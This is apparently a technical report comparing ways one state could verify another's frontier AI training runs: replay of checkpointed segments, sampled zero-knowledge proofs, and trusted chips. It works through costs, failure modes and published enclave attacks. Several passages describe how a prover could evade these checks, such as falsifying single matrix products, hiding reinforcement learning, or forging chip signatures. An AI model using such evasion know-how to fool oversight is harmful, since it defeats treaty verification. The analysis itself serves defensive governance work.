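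## Can proving a random sample of steps make zero-knowledge proofs affordable?

Replay takes little computation because State B checks only a few hundred segments, however long the run was. Zero-knowledge proofs could use the same kind of sampling. State A would commit to its whole record, B would pick some steps at random, and A would prove only those. The extra computation is the proving overhead multiplied by the share of the run that A has to prove. If a proof takes 10,000 times as long as the computation it covers, proving a millionth of the run adds 1%.

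According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), two earlier systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, used random challenges to make a machine-learning service prove some of its training iterations. Cankaya's system overview keeps sampled proofs as a fallback, in case they improve enough to work better than re-running the sampled work on isolated machines.

### One token in a billion

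Inference gives the simplest example. Suppose B wants to confirm that A's data centre only answers queries with an approved model. Proving a token takes a million times as long as generating it, and A sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs. A can then prove one token in a billion, since 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1%.

If A produces M false tokens, B's chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^M. That is 63% for a billion false tokens and 99% for 4.6 billion. This may be good enough, because a billion false tokens with two bytes of hidden data each would carry only 2 gigabytes, while one copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes.

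But this arithmetic treats each token as a separate piece of work. A model generates each token from all the text before it, so the proof has to cover that text too. With 10,000 earlier tokens, a simple proof system would need about 10,000 times as much work, so the same budget would cover only one token in ten trillion.

Newer systems prove a whole generated text at once, which avoids proving the same context again for every token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that one such system, DeepProve, proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute on models with at most 270 million weights. If the overhead were still a million, A could prove one text in a billion for the same 0.1%. But B would now be sampling texts, so a cheater would pack its false tokens into as few texts as possible. At 10,000 false tokens per text, A could again produce about ten trillion of them before B could expect to catch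 one.

Training largely avoids the context problem, because the model processes each training text in a single pass. But each training step is a large computation. If 1% of steps are false, B must check 459 randomly chosen steps for a 99% chance of catching at least one false step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives a rough overhead of 1,000 for Liao and colleagues' proofs of LoRA steps. Even at that overhead, proving 459 steps of a million-step run would take about 46% as much computation as the run itself. The overhead would have to be about 22 to bring this down to 1%, so B has to sample within steps as well.

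### The June 2026 proposal

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed a system that does this for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a fixed body of text.

Before training, A writes a machine-readable specification of one training step. It lists the operations in each layer, the number formats, the order of additions, how the machines exchange data and how the software picks each batch. A then publishes

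h = H(H(specification) ∘ root(dataset) ∘ root(initial weights))

where "root" means the root of a Merkle tree. B sees only h, so the model's architecture stays secret, which existing proof systems do not manage. B can still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

B then picks random items from the committed dataset, and A proves that it ran one full training step on them, starting from the committed weights. This "genesis proof" ties the specification to a computation that A performed.

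During training, A runs deterministic software so that it can later reproduce every bit. At each step it hashes six tensors (arrays of numbers) in every layer: the layer's input and output, and four tensors from the attention block. It publishes the roots in a chain, so that it cannot change one link without changing all the later ones. Network taps on the cables between servers also hash the traffic. Without the taps, A could commit to a consistent record of a run that never took place on those machines.

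The taps use SHA-256, the standard hash function, which is fast enough for a tap but takes about 7,500 equations per operation inside a proof. The GPUs hash A's tensors with Poseidon, which takes about 75 equations per operation but runs far too slowly on ordinary network hardware.

B also commits to a secret random seed before the run. Once the chain is complete, B signs the last link and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The commitment prevents B from switching seeds to inspect something it has become curious about.

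To answer, A loads the stored weights and re-runs the chosen step on its own GPUs. A then gives the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a public checking program and proves that the program ran correctly. The program confirms that A's numbers match the published roots and recalculates only the sampled ones.

Take one entry of a matrix product, in row i and column j. The checker opens row i of the inputs x and column j of the weights w. It then starts from s₀ = 0 and calculates

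sₖ = round(sₖ₋₁ + xᵢₖ · wₖⱼ)

for each k in the committed order. The final sum has to equal the entry that A committed to during training, bit for bit. If the number also crossed the network, the checker looks for it in the tap's record.

This is the GPU's own arithmetic, not a fixed-point version. Inputs are in BF16, a 16-bit format, and running sums are in FP32, a 32-bit format. At the end, B receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

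If the specification is secret, nobody on B's side can read it to check that it describes training. The checker accepts only a fixed list of operations, such as matrix products and activation functions. It would also need to confirm that the backward pass matches the forward pass. Otherwise, A could use permitted operations to write prepared numbers into the weights.

### Seven hours for one proof

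The computation needed for a proof depends on the number of constraints, the equations that the proof has to satisfy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 90 constraints per multiplication and addition, made up of 30 to 50 for the BF16 product and 40 to 60 for adding it to the total and rounding.

The check covers 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of a product's entries are wrong, the probability that the check finds no error is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰.

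The worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers. The inputs are 2,048 tokens, each represented by 16,384 numbers. Training uses every weight matrix in three products: one in the forward pass, one to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and one to find the gradient of the weights. For the attention matrix that produces queries, one sampled entry from each product takes 16,384 multiplications for the first, 16,384 for the second and 2,048 for the third, or 34,816 in total.

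| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Query matrix: 34,816 × 90 × 4,605 | 1.44 × 10¹⁰ constraints |
| All seven weight matrices in a layer | 1.34 × 10¹¹ |
| Whole layer, with attention and activation functions | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |
| All 126 layers | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| Time on 1,024 GPUs, each proving a million constraints a second | About 7 hours |
| Price at $2 per GPU-hour | About $14,000 |

Attention gets a weaker check than the rest of the computation. The GPU never writes attention's intermediate results to main memory, so A cannot commit to them, and the checker has to recalculate each sampled output from the start. To limit this extra computation, the design checks only 500 attention outputs per layer. If 1% of a layer's attention outputs were wrong, B would miss all the errors 0.7% of the time.

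Without sampling inside the matrices, the same proof would need about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints and take about seven years on the same GPUs, so sampling reduces the number of constraints by a factor of about 8,500. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a factor of 82,000, which does not follow from their dimensions, but the seven-hour estimate does not depend on that figure.

They also describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the estimate of 500,000 from Baker and colleagues. But they are comparing a 2–10% slowdown of training with the compute needed for proving. A full-step proof takes 26 million GPU-seconds, while the 2,048 tokens it covers take about five GPU-seconds to process at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Proving therefore takes about five million times as much compute as processing the tokens, which is ten times the estimate from Baker and colleagues. The design is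 practical only because A proves so little of the run, with ten of these proofs covering about a billionth of it.

### Checking the estimate

Nobody has built the system, so all the proving costs are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the number of constraints per multiplication and addition could be anywhere from 50 to 150, and that proving a million constraints a second may be optimistic for floating-point work.

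*ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of decision-tree models, cites a much higher figure from earlier work, in which a single floating-point addition or multiplication takes hundreds to thousands of constraints. At 1,000 constraints per operation, a full-step proof would take almost a week instead of seven hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, since BF16 numbers are short and newer proof systems can replace many bit-level equations with table lookups. A prototype of this one operation would settle much of the uncertainty and would be fairly cheap to build.

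Opening the commitments may also take more computation than the estimate allows for. The estimate includes six Merkle paths per sampled entry, which it puts at under 0.1% of the total. But the checker has to confirm a whole row of inputs and a whole column of weights, 16,384 numbers each. If each number is a separate leaf of the tree, hashing both takes about 2.5 million constraints, more than the 1.5 million for the arithmetic. Packing several numbers into each leaf would reduce this a lot. A would also have to arrange its trees so that the checker could open both rows and columns efficiently, because the backward pass reads the same matrices in the other direction.

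The rounding rule also needs work, since it does not match how real chips round. *Hawkeye* shows that this is solvable. It uses targeted calculations to determine how NVIDIA chips round, how they treat extremely small numbers and in what order they add. Its program then reproduced the chips' matrix products exactly on a CPU in every test. Somebody would still have to turn each chip model's arithmetic rules into constraints.

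### What $326,000 buys

A verifier could ask for many cheap proofs and a few expensive ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this mix for a run of 100,000 steps that costs $100 million:

| Challenge | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
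| A full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| Total | 10,610 | | $326,000 |

This comes to 0.33% of the training budget. Challenging 500 to 1,000 full steps would cost $7–14 million, or 7–14%.

The cheaper mix also gives B much less assurance against careful cheating. If A invents everything in 1% of the steps, the 10,000 small challenges will almost certainly expose it. But A could instead falsify just one matrix product in each of those steps, for example by writing a gradient of its own choice for one weight matrix. A step contains 2,646 such products (126 layers, seven matrices per layer, three products per matrix), so a random challenge to one product has less than a 1 in 250,000 chance of finding a false one. With the whole $326,000 mix, B would catch A about 17% of the time, compared with over 99% for 500 full-step challenges.

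Smaller changes are even harder to find. With 4,605 samples, B has about a 1% chance of missing the error when 0.1% of a product's entries are wrong, and a 63% chance when 0.01% are wrong. B would need ten times as many samples to bring the chance at 0.1% back down to the original 10⁻²⁰. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their protection below 1% "defense-in-depth" rather than a theorem, and leave open how small a change could still be useful to a cheater. If A falsifies only one step in 100,000, ten full-step challenges have a 0.01% chance of including it.

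A limit on total compute is much easier to check, because A would have to cheat on a large scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost at $15,000–25,000 and consider these ways to exceed the limit:

- A trains a larger model than it declared. A wider model has weight matrices of the wrong shape, which the genesis proof would reveal. Extra layers would break the match between the committed layers and the gradients.
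- A trains on α times as much data as it committed to. Q random checks of the inputs catch this with probability 1 − α^(−Q), so seven checks are enough for a 99% chance if A doubled the data. If it added only 10%, B would need 49.
- A trains for more steps than it declared. The machines exchange gradients at every step, so the taps would count too many exchanges.

### A full step is much larger than 2,048 tokens

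The $14,000 proof covers one microbatch of 2,048 tokens. A microbatch is the portion of a batch that a group of GPUs processes at one time. The optimiser updates the weights only after adding up the gradients from every microbatch in the step.

The proposal's figures imply that a real training step would process about 156 million tokens, 76,000 times as many as the proof covers. This assumes a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 steps, with about six operations per weight for each token, or 2.4 × 10¹² per token for this model. Even if the run were split into a million steps, each would contain 15.6 million tokens, or about 7,600 microbatches.

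For the forward pass this makes little difference, because checking one random entry takes the same work however many tokens there are. But every token in the batch contributes to the gradient of a weight, so with 15.6 million tokens, each sampled gradient entry takes 15.6 million multiplications instead of 2,048. Across the 882 weight matrices, that comes to about 5.7 × 10¹⁵ constraints. One proof would then take 66 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $3 million, so the ten full-step challenges in the suggested mix would use about a third of the training budget.

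A different design could avoid most of this. When A re-runs a challenged step, it could commit to each microbatch's gradient separately. The checker would then confirm that the sampled entries add up correctly across all 7,600 microbatches and examine one microbatch in detail. Under the same cost assumptions, this would roughly triple the original budget. But B would then sample microbatches as well as steps, layers and entries, so if A falsified 1% of the microbatches in a step, examining one would expose it only 1% of the time.

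Hashing during training scales better, because a larger batch is also spread across more GPUs. Each of Meta's 16,384 GPUs would hash about 16 gigabytes per step, which takes roughly a fifth of a second at the assumed speed and can partly overlap with training.

Storage limits how long B can wait before challenging a step. The proposal has A keep the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. If a step took five seconds, A would delete each step's weights after about eight minutes. Keeping the weights from a million steps would take 810 petabytes. A could instead save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps in between, or B could issue separate challenges for each 100-step window. In either case, B has to treat a missing answer as a failed check. If B drew another sample instead, A could claim to have lost the data whenever B challenged a false step.

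### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the riskiest part of their plan is proving backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients in the backward pass. They say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They also say nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights.

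The statement is wrong when put that broadly. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which does this for an image classifier with 10 million weights. *zkDL* (2023) had already proved backpropagation through ReLU, a simple activation function, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues themselves credit zkDL with handling tens of millions of weights.

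Elsewhere they claim, more narrowly and correctly, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Kaizen uses fixed-point numbers, so its proofs can use the shortcuts for exact matrix products that don't work with rounding. It also proves the whole step rather than a sample of entries. Kaizen therefore makes it less likely that the backward pass itself is the obstacle, but for B it gives little indication of the resources needed to prove floating-point gradients. The proposal's first target is a language model with a million weights whose proved gradients match the GPU's bit for bit.

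### The 36-month estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years.

The estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems. The three on the critical path are the proof of backpropagation, a faster deterministic attention program, and a way to match the bytes on the network to the tensors in A's record. NVIDIA's communication library has no fixed public format for those bytes. The bytes often hold partial sums from the middle of an exchange, and their layout changes with the settings.

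Both look like ordinary engineering problems, and NVIDIA could make the second much easier by documenting the format. The amount of computation the proofs will need is harder to predict. A demonstration on a small model within three years seems plausible, but a system for frontier runs would also have to handle real batch sizes, traffic inside each server, mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning.

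### The re-run remains

With sampling, a zero-knowledge proof resembles replay: A still has to train deterministically, keep a transcript and re-run whatever B challenges, and B's chance of catching A depends on how much of the run is false and how many checks B makes. The cryptography makes it practically impossible for A to pass a check on a false number, but it can't expose false numbers that B never picks.

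With sampled proofs, A repeats the work on its own machines instead of on the trusted cluster that replay uses. B sees only hashes and a proof, so the two sides no longer need to agree on a cluster that can hold A's secrets.

This secrecy requires A to do far more computation. Replaying the 2,048 tokens in the worked example would take about five GPU-seconds and check every number, while the proof takes 26 million GPU-seconds and checks a few thousand numbers in each matrix. B could therefore use replay for most checks and use proofs only for the parts of the run that A refuses to bring to the cluster, as long as A must commit to the whole record before B chooses what to check.

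## What would each route cost on a frontier run, and where does each stop scaling?

Replay takes far less computation than proofs, but State B also needs machines and State A has to store checkpoints. Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example for adding up these costs, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues priced their own design for it. They assume 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 16,384 H100 chips and a budget of $100 million, and note that published estimates for such runs range from $60 million to $120 million.

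If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the run takes 26.4 million chip-hours, or 67 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $53 million, about half the budget. If the run has a million steps of 5.8 seconds each, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, repeating one of the 10,000 segments between checkpoints takes about 2,640 chip-hours and costs $5,300.

### Replay: storage can cost more than the checks

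Replaying 459 segments gives B a 99% chance of catching at least one false segment if 1% are false. Those replays amount to 4.6% of the run, or $2.4 million of chip time. To keep pace with training, the trusted cluster would need about 750 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses hardware prices that work out at about $50,000 per H100, including its share of servers and networking, so the cluster would cost about $38 million. If B could spread the audit over a year, 140 chips costing $7 million would be enough. The cluster would need at least about 80 chips to hold the model and its training state in memory.

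The 810 gigabytes usually given for a checkpoint of this model cover only the weights, at 16 bits each. To replay an update, B also needs the optimiser's state. A common arrangement is to keep a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages, which comes to 12 bytes per weight, or 4.9 terabytes per checkpoint. All 10,000 checkpoints would take 49 petabytes.

The price of storing those 49 petabytes is uncertain. Baker and colleagues cite $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, which gives $2.2 million for bare drives. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow about $50,000 a year for 81 terabytes, and at that rate the total would be $30 million a year.

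Fewer checkpoints save storage but make each segment longer to replay. If A keeps N checkpoints at a cost of c each, and B replays k segments of a run that cost R, the total is

Nc + kR/N

which is lowest when N = √(kR/c). With 459 replays and bare drives, the best number is about 10,500 checkpoints, and the total is $4.6 million. At the higher storage price it is about 2,850, or one every 350 steps, and the total is $17 million. The two sides would probably disagree about N, because A pays for the storage and B for the replays.

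Auditing during the run avoids most of this storage. In their small-scale tests, Nguyen and colleagues needed 5 to 17 times less storage when the trainer committed to one epoch at a time. Llama's run produces about 150 checkpoints a day. If B drew seven segments from each day's work and A kept everything for two days, A would need only 1.5 petabytes. But if B became suspicious later, it could not go back to an early part of the run.

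A could also store only some checkpoints and rebuild the others when B asks for them, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes. If A kept every tenth checkpoint, it would repeat an average of 4.5 segments before each challenged segment. For 459 challenges, this adds up to 21% of the run, or $11 million, so the method makes sense only when challenges are few or storage is expensive. It also requires deterministic training, because a rebuilt checkpoint must match the hash A has already published.

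Determinism would slow A's training by 1.6–8.2%, if the measurements on a 7-billion-weight model hold at this size. There is some evidence that determinism works on large runs. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic infrastructure, helped by the design of its TPU chips.

If training isn't deterministic, B has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Nguyen and colleagues set their threshold with a complete reference run, which made verification 1.5 to 2.3 times as expensive as retraining the model. On a frontier run, B would have to set the threshold from short segments instead.

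Hardware faults become a serious problem for bit-exact replay on a run this long. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. That would mean roughly 260 to 2,600 errors in this run, far more than the six that Meta reported. If each error changed the weights, 12 to 106 of the 459 replayed segments would fail even though A had been honest. Shorter segments would fail less often because each would contain fewer errors.

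### When the inspectors have different chips

These figures assume that B's cluster uses the same chips as A's, which might not be true between rival states. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI described a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips and has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre. A verifier with only NVIDIA chips could not replay Ascend training directly.

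A could rewrite its code for B's chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The results would then agree only approximately, unless A had trained with reproducible software like Open-1B's. That software uses roughly five times as much compute, which would add more than $200 million to the cost of this run.

B could also emulate A's chips in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using one. Since each segment is a ten-thousandth of the run, emulating one segment would cost about as much as the whole run, $53 million. Emulating one step would cost about $530,000, but emulating one of the 2,646 matrix products in that step would cost about $200 on average.

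The emulators also have to match each chip exactly. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) compared their models with real chips on ten million random inputs and corrected the models until every bit agreed. Cankaya drew on this work to reproduce a complete forward pass of Qwen3-4B (36 blocks). Both cover NVIDIA chips, as does *Hawkeye*. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a general method for other makers' chips, such as AMD's and Intel's, as an open problem.

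Obtaining some of A's own chips would be much cheaper for B. Baker and colleagues note that B could copy just one pod, a connected group of servers, and use the other two methods to check that the chips behave normally.

### Proofs and trusted chips on the same run

Proving every step is infeasible. Even if proving took only 1,000 times as long as training, which is optimistic for current systems, it would cost $53 billion and occupy all 16,384 chips for 184 years.

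Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that generating sampled proofs would cost only $326,000, or about $30 million if the ten full-step proofs cover real batches. A also has to hash its intermediate results during training. A test version of the hashing program slowed training by 1.6–3.3%, and the researchers expect an optimised version to slow it by 0.5–1.5%.

Their budget leaves out the cost of the network taps. The cluster has 2,048 servers, and each tap would need to hash at least 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card manages about 10 gigabytes a second, and a dedicated device that is fast enough is still a design target. Recording the traffic for later is impractical because, at the 100 gigabytes a second that Baker and colleagues assume for each server, 67 days of the cluster's traffic would fill about 1.2 billion terabytes.

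The slowdown from trusted execution depends mainly on how fast protected servers can exchange gradients. If 128 chips hold one copy of the model, each server has to send about 100 gigabytes per step. At 40 gigabytes a second this takes 2.5 seconds, and much of it can overlap with the calculations. If the limit of 3 gigabytes a second that Chrapek and colleagues cite for confidential H100s applies to each server, it takes 34 seconds. Each step would then last about six times as long, and the 67-day run would take more than a year.

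Newer chips could copy protected data much faster. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second for protected copies between one B200 and its CPU. If all eight GPUs in a server could copy at that speed at once, each would need about 1.3 seconds to move its share of the gradients out. Nobody has yet measured how close a real cluster comes to that.

The table compares the routes on this run. "Measured" figures come from tests, usually at a much smaller scale. "Estimated" figures come from published designs, and "calculated" figures follow from the assumptions above.

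| | Replay of 459 segments | Proof of every step | Sampled proofs | Trusted execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover's slowdown | 1.6–8.2% (measured on 7 billion weights) | Depends on the proof system; fixed-point training may also worsen the model | About 2–10% (estimated) | 11–13% at 16 bits on eight B200s (measured); about sixfold on linked H100s (calculated) |
| Extra computation | $2.4 million (calculated) | $53 billion (calculated) | $0.3 million (estimated) to $30 million (calculated) | Almost none |
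| Verifier's hardware | 140–750 H100s, $7–38 million (calculated) | A laptop | A laptop, plus taps on 2,048 servers (calculated) | An ordinary computer |
| Time to answer one challenge | 3.5 hours per segment on 750 chips (calculated) | 1.6 hours per step on all 16,384 chips (calculated) | 20 seconds to 7 hours on 1,024 chips (estimated); 66 days for a full batch (calculated) | Probably seconds; not measured at this scale |
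| Storage | 1.5 petabytes with daily audits, 49 without (calculated) | A few megabytes for the final proof (measured on small models) | 81 terabytes for the last 100 steps (estimated) | A few megabytes of certificates (calculated) |
| Who pays | Prover for slowdown and storage, verifier for replays | Prover | Prover for proofs, verifier for taps | Prover for slowdown and new chips |

A treaty could divide these costs differently, for instance by having B pay for every challenge beyond an agreed number. Otherwise B could demand expensive proofs just to slow A down.

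### The frontier has moved on

The Llama 3.1 405B training run is no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 13 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest runs of 2026 probably used well over the Grok 4 figure, but developers seldom publish their totals.

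Replay can scale to larger runs. If a run 13 times as large is still divided into 10,000 segments, replaying 459 of them still repeats 4.6% of the work. Changes in how developers train models are harder to accommodate.

Developers now spend a much larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute the major capability gains of the preceding months to it. Few figures exist for its share of total compute. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Cursor is the only developer to have said plainly that post-training took more compute than pre-training, and it said so about its coding model Composer 1.5. This is weak evidence about the largest developers because it is a second-hand report about one model built on an existing base.

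Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because the model spends much of its time generating text. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations would take twice as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning. B has to allow for this if it uses A's declared work to account for A's chip time.

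### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small network called the router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each token.

This means replay takes little computation but a lot of storage. A checkpoint has to include every expert, so for a model with a trillion weights it takes up 12 terabytes, including the optimiser's state. If A saved checkpoints after the same number of tokens as for Llama 3.1 405B, it would have to store about 31 times as much data per training operation.

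Rounding also matters more in a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary model, a tiny difference usually has a tiny effect, but when two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert. An honest segment could then fail a replay check that tolerates small differences. Some models also redirect tokens when an expert is busy, so the result for one text depends on the other texts processed with it. For inference, Baker and colleagues solve this by repeating whole batches, and A would need to record exactly how it assembled them. If A also recorded the router's choices, B could more easily find where a replay diverged, but B would still have to check that those choices were correct.

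To prove the training of a mixture-of-experts model, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have A commit to the experts chosen at every step and prove that those experts had the highest scores, with a fixed rule for ties. The amount of proving depends on the experts used, not on the total number of weights, so a trillion-weight model of this kind could take less computation to prove than a dense model of the same size. They have not worked out the computation required in detail, and they have no method yet for matching the network traffic to A's records when the router decides which data go where.

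Trusted chips would not need to repeat the router's choices, but they have to send many small messages between experts. Asad and Grunseid found that a small write from one B200 to another took 14.5 microseconds with protection on and 3.7 with it off. With protection on, their mixture-of-experts model trained only 11% more slowly on eight GPUs in one server. A frontier model would spread its experts over many servers, where messages would take a slower route through the CPUs, and that could slow training much more.

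### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and a program or another model scores them. To make such a run replayable, A has to record the random seed and settings behind each answer, which version of the weights produced it, and how it was scored. Storing the text is cheap, since Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. Storing the weights is harder because some systems generate answers with weights that are several updates old, so A would have to keep every version it used.

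B cannot accept the recorded answers and replay only the updates, because A could do the expensive reinforcement learning in secret and declare only a short run on the resulting answers. Every declared update would then replay correctly. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) does not study verification, but it found that training the original model to imitate the saved answers, in the order the first run produced them, matched the performance of the original reinforcement learning. The answers from the last few steps were often enough to recover the final model's performance.

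B can test for this by checking that the declared weights produced the answers. Running a finished answer through the model in one pass is much faster than generating it word by word. But chips may round differently in the two modes, which can change the choice between two words with nearly equal probabilities. For an exact match, B would have to generate the answers again with the same software and batches.

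Outside tools also complicate replay. B can rerun code that the model ran in a sealed test environment, but a live web search may return different results a week later, and B has only A's record of what came back.

A zero-knowledge proof would have to cover the generation, the scoring and the update. If a trained model does the scoring, A also has to prove how it trained that model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose design so far covers only pre-training, recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed program can score the answers.

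With trusted execution, the chips that generate, score and train would each sign a certificate, and B would check that every batch passed unchanged from one group of chips to the next. A would also have to send new weights to the generating servers repeatedly, over the same slow links between protected servers. Nobody has published a proof or an attested record of this whole loop at frontier scale.

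### Runs spread over several sites

Developers may also begin to split single runs across data centres. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months around 2027, the length beyond which they stop making economic sense. Developers could then add chips or use several clusters at once.

DiLoCo allows training over slow connections by having each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. Rahman models a developer that uses it to hide training from regulators. To match the raw compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the developer would need 625 groups of 50 A100 chips, costing $441 million. Because the arrangement is inefficient, the resulting 250-billion-parameter model would only be as good as one from a well-planned run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a single data centre.

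Replay suits this method in one respect, because each site's work between two rounds of averaging is a chain of steps that B can check separately. But each joint checkpoint must store every site's own weights and optimiser state. That would take 19 terabytes for four sites training Llama 3.1 405B, and 1.9 petabytes for Rahman's 625 groups.

B would also have to check the averaging. Sites often compress the changes they send, and some methods save what the compression left out and add it to the next message. A has to include this saved data in the transcript, or the replay will not match. If sites send their updates without waiting for one another, A must also record the order in which the updates arrived. A newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, works this way and can combine different chip models in one run, so B might need chips of each model.

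The sampled-proof design requires B to control a tap on every link between servers. On a run across several sites, other companies or states may own some of those links. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not settled how to combine records from sites whose clocks differ, or what to do if a site supplies false records.

Trusted execution may add little delay between sites if their connections are already slow. The links in Rahman's scenario run at 100 megabits a second, and even an H100 in confidential mode, limited to 3 gigabytes a second, is 240 times faster. Protection could still slow the servers within each site. Every site would also need chips that can sign a record of their work, which the A100s in Rahman's scenario cannot do.

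## Whom does each route require the two sides to trust?

In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be the prover in its own data centres and the verifier in the other's. Each would fear being deceived as verifier and losing secrets as prover. Lawfare suggests that the two could check each other's compliance using techniques that compute on private data without revealing it. But every route relies on chips, clusters or cables that somebody has to make, install and guard.

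### Trusted chips depend on their maker

Trusted execution protects the prover's secrets fairly well, because the weights and data stay on the prover's machines and the verifier receives only signed hashes. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* argues that verification may therefore not require giving up privacy. But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

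Suppose China relies on NVIDIA's signed reports to check an American training run. NVIDIA, an American company, burns a secret key into every chip. If NVIDIA kept copies of these keys and the US government obtained them, American officials could sign reports about work that the chips never did. China could not tell, because the signatures would be valid.

If the NVIDIA chips are in China, the United States has less reason to doubt the signatures, but China has to worry that an American design contains a hidden leak or an off switch. If China uses Huawei chips instead, the United States would have to trust Huawei.

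Publishing the chip's design would only partly help, because the factory might build something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur could hide a flaw in a circuit design that the chip maker buys from another company, alter the chemistry of a few transistors, or swap the silicon during packaging, and a software update cannot repair any of these changes.

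Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic systems both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI chips are far more complex, with billions of transistors.

A saboteur who secretly changes a chip risks being exposed. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people in a manufacturing company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because such a change needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. A government could order those people to keep quiet, but any one of them might talk.

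### Researchers keep breaking enclaves

The verifier also has to trust that nobody has broken the protection since the chip left the factory. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. The table below draws on Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* (2025), SecurityWeek, Tom's Hardware and The Hacker News (2026), and on the vendors' notices, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

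| Attack | Dates | Protection broken | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Published 30 September 2025 | Intel SGX | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Published 30 September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Vendors replied 28 October 2025 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel kept its position; AMD plans no fix |
| StackWarp | Patches available since July 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD rated it low severity |
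| Fabricked | Reported to AMD August 2025, published April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Patches for three processor generations |
| Skyfall and Mior | First fixes dated 12 August 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Further updates planned for November and December 2026 |

On 14 September 2026 The Hacker News reported another attack, DDRop, on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail require physical access to the server. According to Intel, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on an older generation of its server processors, but TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to newer ones. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could use TEE.fail to obtain signing keys and then undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode also depends on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, as Gu and colleagues explain, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats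 the GPU's protection.

Intel and AMD's replies are easier to defend for cloud computing, where the provider has its own reasons to keep strangers away from the servers. Even there, Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. The objection is much stronger under a treaty, because the prover owns the building and employs the guards.

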